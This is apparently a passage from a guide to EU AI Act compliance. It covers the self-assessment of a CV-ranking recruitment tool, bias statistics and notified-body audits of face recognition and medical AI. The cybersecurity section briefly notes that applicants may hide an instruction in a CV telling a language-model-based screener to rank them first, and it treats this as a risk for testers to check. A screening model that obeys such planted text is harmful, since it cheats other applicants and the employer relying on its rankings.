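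Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That is the Commission's political position, and the Court of Justice may disagree. The exemption probably protects a research model that the company never releases or uses in its business. It is a weak defence for other models, and it gets weaker the more the company relies on them. In-house evaluators should record whether each version they tested was on the market, in internal use or purely experimental, because the company's legal position may depend on it.

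### Staff and money

Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. The Next Web reported that the unit enforcing the rules on advanced models had 36 people. METR's team inside Anthropic has six. Placing a team that size at each of six companies would occupy the whole unit and leave nobody to read Model Reports, handle incidents or prepare a legal case.

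Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office is to have "adequate resources", including enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the EU's normal budget procedure will determine the amount. The amendments also give the Office more work, since it now supervises AI systems as well as models. Recovering costs from companies that break the rules will help only after the Office has paid for an investigation and won its case.

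Mätzler says the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The office can also bring in outside experts, but Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and the review of their contracts may reduce the number further. He cites a report by the Swiss think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

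Pour Demain also campaigns for tougher enforcement, so a high figure from it is to be expected. In an open letter described by Uuk, it and other groups point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies say about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. With about 40 people, the AI Office can send letters to dozens of companies and perhaps evaluate one or two models thoroughly at a time. It can't routinely repeat the tests in the Model Reports it receives, so most of those results will go unchecked unless something in them looks wrong.

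## Testing and self-assessing a recruitment tool

Suppose a software company with 60 employees sells a tool that reads job applications, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and shows recruiters a ranked list. Recruitment is one of the uses listed in Annex III, so from 2 December 2027 the company must complete a conformity assessment before putting a new tool of this kind on the market. Under Article 43, the company does the assessment itself, using the internal control procedure in Annex VI, which involves no notified body. A tester employed by the company produces much of the evidence, and the company decides whether it is good enough.

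### Why the tool is high-risk

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. It planned to close the consultation on 23 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Secure Privacy, a vendor, says in its blog post *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* that the consultation closed on 23 July, and expects a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines won't be binding, but they describe a tool almost identical to this one. Their example compares CVs with a job description and produces scores or a "top 5" for recruiters, who may override it. The Commission classes it as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision.

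Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose use is listed in Annex III. A system can qualify if it does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment that comes later.

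The ranking tool does none of these. It also fails to qualify because it profiles applicants, and the exemption never covers profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work, which includes predicting how well applicants would do a job. Adding a human reviewer wouldn't make the tool exempt, because the European Commission says a provider can't make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement.

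The company also can't get an exemption by splitting the tool into components. A component that only copies CVs into a database might be exempt if sold alone, but the Commission assesses linked components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service wouldn't exempt the tool either if the company's sales material is aimed at recruiters.

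Other recruitment software is harder to classify. The European Commission would exempt an interview scheduler, a tool that checks whether an applicant is on an official register of lawyers, and one that organises CVs into a database recruiters can search. It would not exempt a tool that searches online profiles against a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist. A CV database that ranks its search results by how well people fit the job does much the same as the shortlisting tool, and an ordinary software update could add that feature. The tester should therefore check the classification again whenever the product changes.

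A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning before sale, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to an authority that asks for it.

### Properties without pass marks

The requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 8 to 15, which Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces as amended. Article 11 is about the technical file. The table covers the other articles that matter to the tester. The Act sets no metric or pass mark for any of the properties in the table.

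| Article | What the Act requires | What the company has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Remaining risk that is "judged to be acceptable" | How much risk is acceptable, and who judges |
| 10, data | "Sufficiently representative" data, as complete and free of errors as possible | Which applicants the data must represent, and how closely |
| 12, logs | A record of events relevant to risks and monitoring | Which events to record, and in what detail |
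| 13, instructions | Operation transparent enough for users to interpret the output | How to check that recruiters understand a score |
| 14, human oversight | Effective oversight by people | How many bad rankings recruiters should catch |
| 15, accuracy | An "appropriate level" | What the tool should be accurate at, and how accurate |
| 15, robustness | As much resilience to errors as possible | Which errors to test, and how far a rank may move |
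| 15, cybersecurity | Resilience to outsiders who try to alter its output | Which attacks to try, and how many may succeed |

Until the standards for these tests are finished, the company has to defend its own choices.

### Setting the threshold first

Article 9 gives the tester one firm rule about method, which is to test the tool against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The company therefore can't see a disappointing result and then set a threshold just below it.

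The Act doesn't define a probabilistic threshold, but a reasonable reading is a threshold that allows for chance. For example, the company might decide in advance that two experienced recruiters, working without the scores, should also choose to interview at least 70% of the applicants the tool puts at the top. It might also require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 70%. If the recruiters agree with the tool on 160 of 200 applicants, the result is 80%, with a Wilson interval of about 74% to 85%, and the tool passes. If they agree on 16 of 20, the result is still 80%, but the interval starts at about 58% and the tool fails. The tester should date the plan and store it somewhere she can't edit it unnoticed.

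The tester can't choose sensible metrics until she knows the risks. Article 9 requires the company to consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a recruiter with 900 applications might automatically reject everyone ranked below 50th, or an employer might use a tool developed for office jobs to hire nurses. The company must first try to remove such risks by design, then control those it can't remove, and finally give users information and, where appropriate, training. So if the software can be made to refuse job types it was never tested on, that is better than a warning in the manual.

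The company also has to consider whether the tool is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Many apprentices are under 18, and the Commission treats apprenticeship recruitment as high-risk too.

### What the training data assumes

Article 10 covers the data used for training, validation (tuning the model during development) and testing. The tester checks where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, what is missing, and whether it suits the places and jobs where employers will use the tool. For example, German engineers' CVs are poor data for a tool that will assess applicants for shop work in Portugal.

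The company must also write down what it assumes the data measures, which is where many hiring tools are weakest. If the training data labels past applicants as "good" because an employer hired them, the model learns employers' preferences, including any prejudices. Labels based on performance reviews have a different problem, because nobody has reviewed the applicants who were rejected. Cleaning the data fixes neither problem, so the tester should state in the file what the label is and what it leaves out.

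Article 10 requires the company to examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where outputs influence later inputs, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. This tool's outputs can influence its later inputs because recruiters mostly interview people near the top of the list. If the company retrains the model on the recruiters' choices, the model partly learns from its own earlier rankings.

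### Logs, instructions and the recruiter

Article 12 requires the tool to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The Act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, so the tester has to work out what someone investigating a ranking would need. The logs should probably include, at a minimum, the model version, the job description, the application as the tool read it, the score, the rank and any change the recruiter made. A good test is to try to reproduce a ranking from three months ago using only the logs. Access to the logs needs to be limited because they contain applicants' CVs. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

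The instructions for use must include the tool's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. When appropriate, they must also give the tool's performance for particular groups. The tester should write this part together with the people who will read it. Even correct instructions have failed if recruiters think an applicant with 72 points is clearly better than one with 70 when the tool can't reliably separate them.

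Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the tool, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too much. Recruiters who can override the tool may still not do so when it is wrong. To check, the tester could plant 20 obviously wrong rankings in a realistic set, for instance by moving a very strong applicant to 90th place. If recruiters notice only six, the company shouldn't count their review as much of a safeguard. It could then hide the scores until the recruiter has read the application, and repeat the test.

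### Accuracy, odd files and hidden text

Accuracy is hard to define for a ranking tool because there is no correct ranking to compare against. Agreement with expert recruiters measures whether the tool copies them, and later job performance is known only for people the employer hired. The tester can use more than one measure and explain what each misses. The company has to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions, so customers will at least see which metrics it chose, even if they are flattering.

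Robustness is easier to test. She can submit the same CV as a Word file, a two-column PDF and a scan, then add spelling mistakes or remove a date. If the layout alone moves the applicant from 8th place to 60th, the tool isn't robust. She should also check who is affected, since applicants who use unusual formats may have a disability or come from another country.

Applicants are a cybersecurity risk because they have a motive to attack the tool and need no special access to try. They can hide keywords in white text on a white page or, if the tool uses a language model, hide an instruction to rank them first. Article 15 also mentions attacks that corrupt the training data or the pre-trained components the company built on. A small company may know little about how a supplier trained a component, and the written agreement with suppliers under Article 25 should help with this.

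### A worked bias test

Suppose the tester runs the tool on past applications and counts how many people in each of two groups it shortlists. The tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 applicants (30%) in the first group and 44 of 200 (22%) in the second, a gap of 8 percentage points.

To estimate how much of that could be chance, she can use the standard interval for a difference between two proportions:

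(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shortlisting rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. The square root is about 0.033, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 14.4 points. The interval excludes zero, so a gap this large would be unusual if the tool shortlisted both groups at the same underlying rate.

If the second group has only 50 applicants and the tool shortlists 11, the rate is still 22% and the gap still 8 points. But the interval now runs from about −3.8 to 19.8 points, so the data are consistent with no gap and also with a gap of almost 20 points.

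Neither result settles whether the tool complies. Suppose the job in the larger sample legally requires a driving licence, which 600 of the 1,000 applicants in the first group have and 88 of the 200 in the second. If the tool shortlists half the licence holders in each group and nobody else, it selects 300 and 44 applicants, the same figures as before, but there is no gap among qualified applicants. If driving is a minor part of the job and the employer demanded a licence out of habit, however, the requirement itself may be the problem.

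Under EU equality law, a neutral-looking rule is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't justify it as an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. Whether a rule meets that definition is a legal judgment about a particular job, which a statistical test can't make, but the tester can supply useful evidence. If the gap between groups comes mostly from a penalty for career breaks, for example, she can remove the penalty and run the test again. If the gap shrinks and the tool works equally well, the company will find it hard to argue that the penalty is necessary.

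The smaller sample is no more reassuring. If the true rates were 30% and 22%, a test with 1,000 applicants in one group and 50 in the other would give an interval excluding zero only about a quarter of the time. To raise that to 80%, she would need about 280 people in the second group. When a company tests small groups and reports "no significant difference", the result mostly shows that it didn't collect enough data to detect one.

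Comparing ten independent pairs of groups at the 95% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Results can also vary with the length of the shortlist, since a tool may treat two groups alike in its top 300 but not in its top 20. Even when shortlisting rates are equal, the tool may be discriminating if the applicants in one group were better qualified. Testers should decide which groups to compare, which list lengths to use and how to respond to a gap before they look at the data. Article 10 requires "appropriate measures" against bias but doesn't specify how large a gap is unacceptable.

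### When the test may use sensitive data

To compare ethnic groups, the tester has to know each applicant's ethnicity. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't among them, so she can compare women with men, or older with younger applicants, under the ordinary data protection rules.

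For the special categories, the European Parliament and Council replaced the Act's old rule with Article 4a in 2026. A provider of a high-risk system may exceptionally use such data to detect and correct bias, to the extent strictly necessary, if it meets all these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job effectively.
- The company limits re-use technically and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
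- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives or gets access to the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its data protection records explain why it needed this data and why other data wouldn't have worked.

Because of the first condition, the tester can begin with a test that needs no real person's data. She scores fictional CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name and sees whether the scores change. This test would miss a tool that ignores names but marks people down for a foreign degree, so if she suspects that kind of indirect effect, she has a much better reason to ask for real data. She should record what she tried first.

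The ban on sharing complicates outside testing. It is unclear from the article whether a testing firm working under the company's instructions counts as another party. A cautious company would let the firm write the test and have its own staff run it. Employers are more likely to hold data on ethnicity, but they apparently can't pass it on to the company under this article. As deployers, they may now use sensitive data to test for bias themselves under the same conditions, though the article doesn't require them to. An employer could run the comparison and send the company only the totals, such as 44 out of 200.

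The company can use the new legal basis before December 2027, because the legislators made it available early so that providers could prepare. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies asked in January 2026 for such processing to remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The final text keeps the strict necessity test. The data may still be poor, because applicants can decline to state their ethnicity and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

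### The technical file

Annex IV lists nine items that the technical documentation must contain. The tester contributes to almost all of them.

| Annex IV item | What it covers | What the tester supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, connected software, hardware, user interface and instructions | The exact version she tested |
| 2. Development | Design choices, what the tool optimises for, architecture, data, oversight, testing and cybersecurity | Test data, metrics, results on discriminatory impact, logs, and dated and signed reports |
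| 3. Functioning and control | Capabilities, limits, foreseeable side effects and input data | Accuracy overall and by group, and when it falls |
| 4. Choice of metrics | Why the metrics suit this system | The argument for each metric, and what it misses |
| 5. Risk management | The process under Article 9 | The test behind each decision to accept or reduce a risk |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes over the system's life | New results for each changed version |
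| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or the other solutions used | A full description of her methods where no standard exists |
| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | Nothing, since the company draws it up |
| 9. Monitoring | How the company will evaluate performance after sale, including the monitoring plan | What to track, and which results should trigger a new test |

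Item 2 requires the people responsible to sign the test reports. The tester should therefore make sure a report records what she did, which tests failed, and which tests she had no time to run. Item 4 deserves care even though it is short, because without a standard to cite, the company has to use it to persuade an authority that it measured the right thing.

The company can use the Commission's simplified form because it is a small or medium-sized enterprise. The 2026 amendments extended this option to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. A company that wants to simplify its documentation must use the official form, not its own shorter version. The form reduces the writing, but the tool must still meet the same requirements under Articles 9 to 15, so a start-up that describes its bias test in half a page still has to run the test properly.

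### Signing, registering and watching the tool

Under Annex VI, the provider must verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that the technical file shows the tool meets the requirements, and that it develops and monitors the tool as the file describes. An easy way to check the last of these is to ask someone who didn't write the file to trace one requirement to the raw test results.

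The company then signs the EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the tool's compliance. Because the tool processes personal data, the company must also state in the declaration that the tool complies with EU data protection law. The company adds the CE marking, which can be digital, and keeps the declaration and the technical file for ten years after the tool goes on the market.

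Before sale, the company also registers itself and the tool in the EU database. The public entry for a recruitment tool includes a short description of the tool's data and logic, the declaration and the instructions for use. The instructions include the tool's accuracy levels, so a rejected applicant who knows which tool the employer used could look them up. The company keeps the full test reports, which are not part of the public entry.

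After the tool is sold, Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its life. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, according to the European Parliament and Council. The rules start three months after that deadline, so the company should draft its own plan earlier and adjust it once the guidance is published. For this tool, the plan might compare shortlisting rates each quarter, count how often recruiters override the ranking, and check whether the mix of applicants still resembles the test data. Pooling totals from many employers can reveal a gap that no single employer has enough applicants to detect.

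Some customers, such as public hospitals, must assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it. A private manufacturer recruiting for its own factory generally doesn't have to. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

A company that substantially changes the tool must repeat the conformity assessment. If the tool keeps learning after sale, changes that the company planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. The tester therefore has a reason to define in advance how far retraining may alter the model, and to test the model at the limits of that range.

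Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in hiring can count even if nobody is physically hurt. The provider must report as soon as it has established a link between its tool and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is two days if the infringement is widespread, which broadly means that it harms people's collective interests in several member states, as a tool sold across Europe could easily do.

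It is hard to decide when a bad statistic becomes an incident. An 8-point gap in the quarterly figures isn't yet a breach of equality law, for the reasons above, but the company can't wait for a court ruling before looking into it. The plan should specify who investigates such a gap and how quickly. The company must investigate any reportable incident, and must inform the authorities before changing the tool in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The developers will want to fix the tool at once, so the tester should keep a copy of the version involved.

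### Should the company mark its own work?

Self-assessment is open to the objection that the company wants to sell the tool. The company chooses the metrics, thresholds and test data, decides whether the results are good enough, and signs the declaration. The law sets few pass marks, so the company can do all this honestly and still make a series of choices that suit it.

The problem is worse in recruitment because the people harmed rarely find out. Rejected applicants don't see how the tool ranked the other 899 people, so authorities that wait for complaints will miss most discriminatory tools. The company may also have decided that its product was exempt, so there may be no test file to inspect. The 2026 amendments removed from the public registration form the summary of why a provider considers its system exempt, which makes such decisions harder for outsiders to question. Authorities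 can still ask for the full reasoning.

One argument for self-assessment is that the company's engineers know the data and the product's weak points better than an outside assessor would, and can test every version, whereas a yearly audit covers only one. A 60-person firm may also struggle to pay for an outside assessment, and Europe would need many more qualified assessors if outside assessments were required. Authorities can still check the company's conclusions by demanding the file and the datasets, and national equality bodies can obtain documents through those authorities. Misleading an authority is itself punishable. Tax returns work similarly, since most people complete their own under the threat of an inspection.

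In New York City, by contrast, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city has enforced these rules, known as Local Law 144, since July 2023. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In the worked example, 22% divided by 30% gives 0.73. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish 0.73 and keep using the tool. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

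Few audits have appeared. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell whether an employer has no such tool or has ignored the law. Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and also found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

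Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

New York's experience weakens the claim that bringing in an independent auditor would solve the problem. The auditors could examine only the tools that employers sent them, and few employers appear to have sent any. This is poor evidence that companies assess themselves well, though, because New York's law never tried self-assessment. The EU has avoided part of New York's mistake. It puts the main duties on the company that sells the tool, covers ranking tools even when a recruiter makes the final decision, and sets fines far higher than New York's maximum of $1,500 per violation. But like New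 York, the EU lets companies decide whether they are covered and depends on authorities to actively look for violations.

Self-assessment is therefore defensible for recruitment tools as long as authorities inspect files at random, including the reasoning of companies that claim an exemption. If they don't, a company's declaration of conformity will be weak evidence that its tool complies. The Commission could then adopt a delegated act under Article 43 requiring notified bodies to assess these tools, but it would first have to consider how well self-assessment had worked and whether notified bodies had the capacity to take over.

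## Auditing a biometric system or a medical device

A company that sells a recruitment tool can assess its own product, but one that sells face recognition will usually need an outside auditor. Such a firm might supply football stadiums with software that compares every face at the gates with a watchlist of 500 banned supporters and alerts the stewards when it finds a match. Other laws, such as data protection law, determine whether a stadium may do this. If it may, the firm will have to complete a conformity assessment before putting a new system of this kind on the market from 2 December 2027.

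Makers of diagnostic software also need an auditor, but their products already go through an outside audit as medical devices. The AI requirements become part of that audit on 2 August 2028.

### When a biometric provider can't assess itself

Annex III lists three kinds of biometric system: those that identify people remotely, those that sort people by sensitive traits such as ethnicity, and those that infer emotions. It doesn't list systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone's face unlock.

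Under Article 43(1), the provider of a listed system can choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are late or inadequate. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction on one part, the compulsory audit covers only that part, according to the text reproduced by Springlex (2024).

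The stadium firm doesn't yet have this choice. It would need standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, such as accuracy, data and human oversight, but the only finished standard is about quality management. When the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, it said common specifications were late too.

So whether face recognition gets an outside audit depends on how complete the standards are, not on how dangerous the system is. There is some logic to this, because a firm without a standard invents its own tests, and somebody else should judge whether they are any good. Once a standard exists, an authority can later check the firm's work against an agreed method. But a supporter whom the system mistakes for someone else faces the same risk in both cases. When the standards are complete, the firm will be able to sign its own declaration, as the recruitment company does.

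### Systems for police and border authorities

Providers can normally choose any notified body. But if the system is meant for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Under Article 74(8), this is the national data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions of independence. For systems meant for the EU's own institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

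A public authority has no commercial reason to please the provider, and it is easier to trust with police data than a private company. But the same authority both approves the system and supervises it afterwards, so if it misses a serious flaw during the audit, it will later have to find fault with its own certificate. It also needs staff who can test face recognition, which most data protection work doesn't require.

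This rule applies only when there is an audit. Article 43(1) doesn't exclude police systems from self-assessment, so a provider that has fully applied the standards could assess its own police system.

### Inside the audit

*Annex VII* requires the firm to make two applications, one for its quality management system (the procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products) and one for the product's technical file. In each, the firm declares that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body, so it can't seek several assessments and use the most favourable.

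The auditor first checks the quality system against Article 17. The auditor might ask who can stop a release after a failed test, then look for a case in which someone did. The firm must tell the notified body about any planned change to the approved quality system, and the body decides whether the change requires a new assessment.

He then examines the technical file, the same kind of file that the recruitment company writes for itself. Where relevant, he gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, but only as far as his task requires. The firm can provide this access remotely, which matters when the data consists of millions of faces. He could check, for example, whether anyone in the test set also appears in the training set, which would make the results look better than they should.

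If the evidence is insufficient, the notified body's auditor can ask for more or tell the firm to run further tests. If the firm's tests still don't satisfy the auditor, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself. This is the biggest difference from self-assessment, in which nobody outside the company has to test the system before it is sold.

The auditor can examine the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable ways to judge conformity. The examination must also be necessary for that judgment, and the auditor must make a reasoned request. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies. By contrast, the AI Office can ask for a general-purpose model's weights at the start of an evaluation if the purpose justifies it.

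The restriction may matter little for the stadium system, since an auditor can measure how often the system confuses two faces without seeing its parameters. It matters more if the auditor suspects a hidden weakness, such as a pattern on clothing that makes the system miss a face. The auditor should record which questions each black-box test left unanswered, because that record will be needed to justify a request for access to the parameters.

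### What the auditor might test

The firm's file might state that the software wrongly matches two different people only once in a million comparisons. (All the figures in this example are invented.) That sounds excellent, but the software compares each visitor with everyone on the watchlist. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging an innocent visitor is:

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

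Here f is the false match rate and N is the number of people on the watchlist. If f is one in a million and N is 500, each person who isn't on the watchlist has about a 0.05% chance of triggering a false alert. A crowd of 40,000 would produce about 20 false alerts per game. If ten banned supporters turn up and the system recognises nine, about two-thirds of its alerts are still wrong. The auditor would therefore want to assess human oversight as well as accuracy, including what the stewards do after an alert.

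An average can also hide a difference between groups. If the false match rate is five times as high for a group that makes up 10% of the crowd as for everyone else, that group gets about 10 of the 28 false alerts, but the overall rate rises only from 1 to 1.4 in a million.

Checking such small rates takes a lot of data. If a test produces no false matches in n independent comparisons, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the false match rate is roughly 3/n. To support a claim of one in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million independent comparisons with no false matches. Photographs of 2,450 different people give that many pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each person appears in 2,449 of them and one face that resembles many others can cause many errors. To make the same claim for each ethnic group, the auditor would need at least that many people in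 every group.

Annex VII sets no error rate at which the firm fails. The auditor judges whether the accuracy is appropriate for the purpose, and two auditors could reasonably disagree. VDE, a German testing and standards organisation, says that a forthcoming conformity assessment standard, which it calls prEN 18285, should help notified bodies assess systems more consistently.

### The certificate and later checks

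If the system passes, the notified body issues a Union technical documentation assessment certificate, which states any conditions on its validity. Under Article 44, the certificate lasts for up to four years for systems in Annex III and up to five for those covered by product laws in Annex I. The body can renew it for the same maximum period after a reassessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time. Providers can appeal the body's decisions.

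If the system fails the assessment, the notified body must give detailed reasons. If the problem is the training data, the refusal must explain what was wrong with the data, and the firm must retrain the model before applying again. Retraining could cost more than the rest of the audit, so the firm should have someone examine its data critically long before it applies.

The firm must also report any change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. The notified body then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment. Changes that look commercial can also require a report. If the firm started offering watchlists of 50,000 people, the same software would produce about 1,950 false alerts per game instead of 20.

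After certification, the body periodically audits the quality system, though Annex VII doesn't specify how often. It can also visit where the firm designs and tests its software, and retest certified products. An annual audit would miss most updates to a product that changes every fortnight, so the main protection between visits is the firm's own reports of changes.

### Who may do the audit

Only a designated body can carry out these audits. According to *Recital 126*, reproduced by DATUREX (2024), the legislators wanted such bodies to be independent, competent, free of conflicts of interest and adequately protected against cyberattacks. Article 31 sets out detailed requirements for this.

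A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its managers and assessors may be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, though the body may use an assessed system it needs for its operations. It can't do anything, particularly consultancy, that might conflict with its independence. These rules are stricter than those for experts who evaluate models for the AI Office, whose past contracts the Commission must consider but may accept.

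A notified body must always have enough technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data they use and the Act's requirements. It can subcontract parts of an audit if the provider agrees, but its own staff must be able to judge the subcontractor's work. The eight-person firm that tests general-purpose models could therefore work as a subcontractor without becoming a notified body. However, under Annex VII, a notified body that is dissatisfied with the provider's tests must "itself directly" carry out its own, which may leave less room for subcontractors.

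A body can show its competence through accreditation, a formal attestation from the national accreditation body. The European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of these national bodies, prefers the standard EN ISO/IEC 17065 for Annex VII audits, but this preference isn't binding. The standard is for bodies that certify products, and the association chose it because the audit covers more than a management system, according to *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026).

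The body then applies to its country's notifying authority, which checks it and notifies the Commission and the other member states. Notified bodies take their name from this step, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Notification*. The Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the body is accredited, or two months if it relies on other evidence.

Annex XIV, added by the 2026 amendments, contains codes that define what each body may audit. One code identifies the product or biometric use, and another identifies the technology.

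| Code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AIP 0102 to 0112 | AI in products under the laws in Section A of Annex I; medical devices are AIP 0111 |
| AIB 0201 | Remote biometric identification |
| AIB 0202 | Biometric categorisation |
| AIB 0203 | Emotion recognition |
| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 to 0205 | Machine learning on structured data, signals and audio, text, or images and video, and systems that learn from their environment |
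| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models |
| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

The stadium system needs an auditing body with the codes AIB 0201 and AIH 0204, the code for images and video. A tool that detects emotions in callers' voices needs a body with AIB 0203 and AIH 0202. If the stadium firm rebuilt its product on a general-purpose model, the body would also need AIH 0301, so the firm might have to find another one.

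### Auditing a diagnostic device

Software that flags suspected melanoma in photographs of skin is a medical device. EU medical-device law requires a notified body to check most diagnostic software before sale. If this software needs that check, it also counts as high-risk under the AI Act.

Under the amended Article 43(3), the manufacturer follows the medical-device procedure, and the auditor checks the AI requirements as part of it. The auditor also assesses the AI quality system and has the same powers over data, tests and model access as the stadium auditor. The rules on retraining and later surveillance apply too. The manufacturer can integrate the AI procedures into its existing medical-device quality system.

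The amended Article 43(3) adds an audit of the quality system and later surveillance of it. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for the German accreditation body but write in a personal capacity, compared Annex VII with the procedures in EU product laws and found that many of those procedures don't make either step compulsory. An auditor might therefore check a product's design thoroughly and never ask how the company will handle the next software update. Their paper analysed the old Article 43(3) and came out on 17 July 2026, a week before the amended version was published. Their criticism no longer holds for products still covered by Article 43(3).

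Jacobs and colleagues raise another objection that still holds. A product's AI is high-risk only if product law already requires an outside check, and those laws mostly rank products without considering what AI adds to the risk. Their example is custom-made medical devices. Software made for an individual patient could inform a decision that might kill him, yet fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, because custom-made devices generally don't need an outside check unless they are high-risk implants. Medical-device law has other safeguards for such products, but they weren't written with AI in mind.

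Some product laws let manufacturers avoid a notified body if they follow harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only by also following harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements in Articles 8 to 15. A device that falls under both medical-device law and Annex III, such as a tool that reads emotions to help diagnose depression, goes through the conformity assessment in medical-device law.

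| | Stadium face recognition | Melanoma software |
|---|---|---|
| AI rules apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Procedure | Annex VII | Medical-device procedure, with parts of Annex VII added |
| Could the provider assess itself? | Yes, once it can fully apply standards or common specifications | No, if medical-device law requires a notified body |
| Codes the auditor needs | AIB 0201 and AIH 0204 | AIP 0111 and AIH 0204 |
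| Longest certificate under Article 44 | Four years | Five years |

The Commission may still reduce the requirements for the melanoma software. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where product laws already give equal or better protection, so that it can limit the matching duties in the AI Act. It must also publish guidance on avoiding duplicate work by 1 August 2027. Auditors who write their checklists before then should expect to revise them.

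### Can existing medical auditors do the work?

Designating new bodies takes time, so the European Union temporarily lets bodies already designated under product laws assess AI. A medical-device body can do this before it is designated under the AI Act if its existing designation included a check of four requirements from Article 31: independence from the provider, no conflicting activities, professional competence, and staff who understand AI.

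The last of these is the hardest to show. A body's medical designation is good evidence that it is independent, but whoever designated it may never have checked whether its staff understood machine learning. A body that relies on this route should check that its own assessment has a passage covering AI. If it doesn't, the body should apply for designation before taking on clients.

These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. They can submit a single application and go through one joint assessment if the product law provides for it. A body designated under several product laws needs to apply only once.

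According to the recitals, the temporary power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026. It would therefore expire in late January 2028, six months before the AI rules for medical devices start in August 2028 and the first audit becomes compulsory. But Article 43(3) sets a deadline only for the application, not for the power, so a body that applied in time could argue that it may continue until it gets a decision. That is probably the better reading, because only the article is binding. A manufacturer would still be safer with a body that has its full designation before August 2028.

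A body that misses the January deadline can apply later, according to the recitals, but it probably can't assess AI in the meantime.

### Machinery has left, and medical devices may follow

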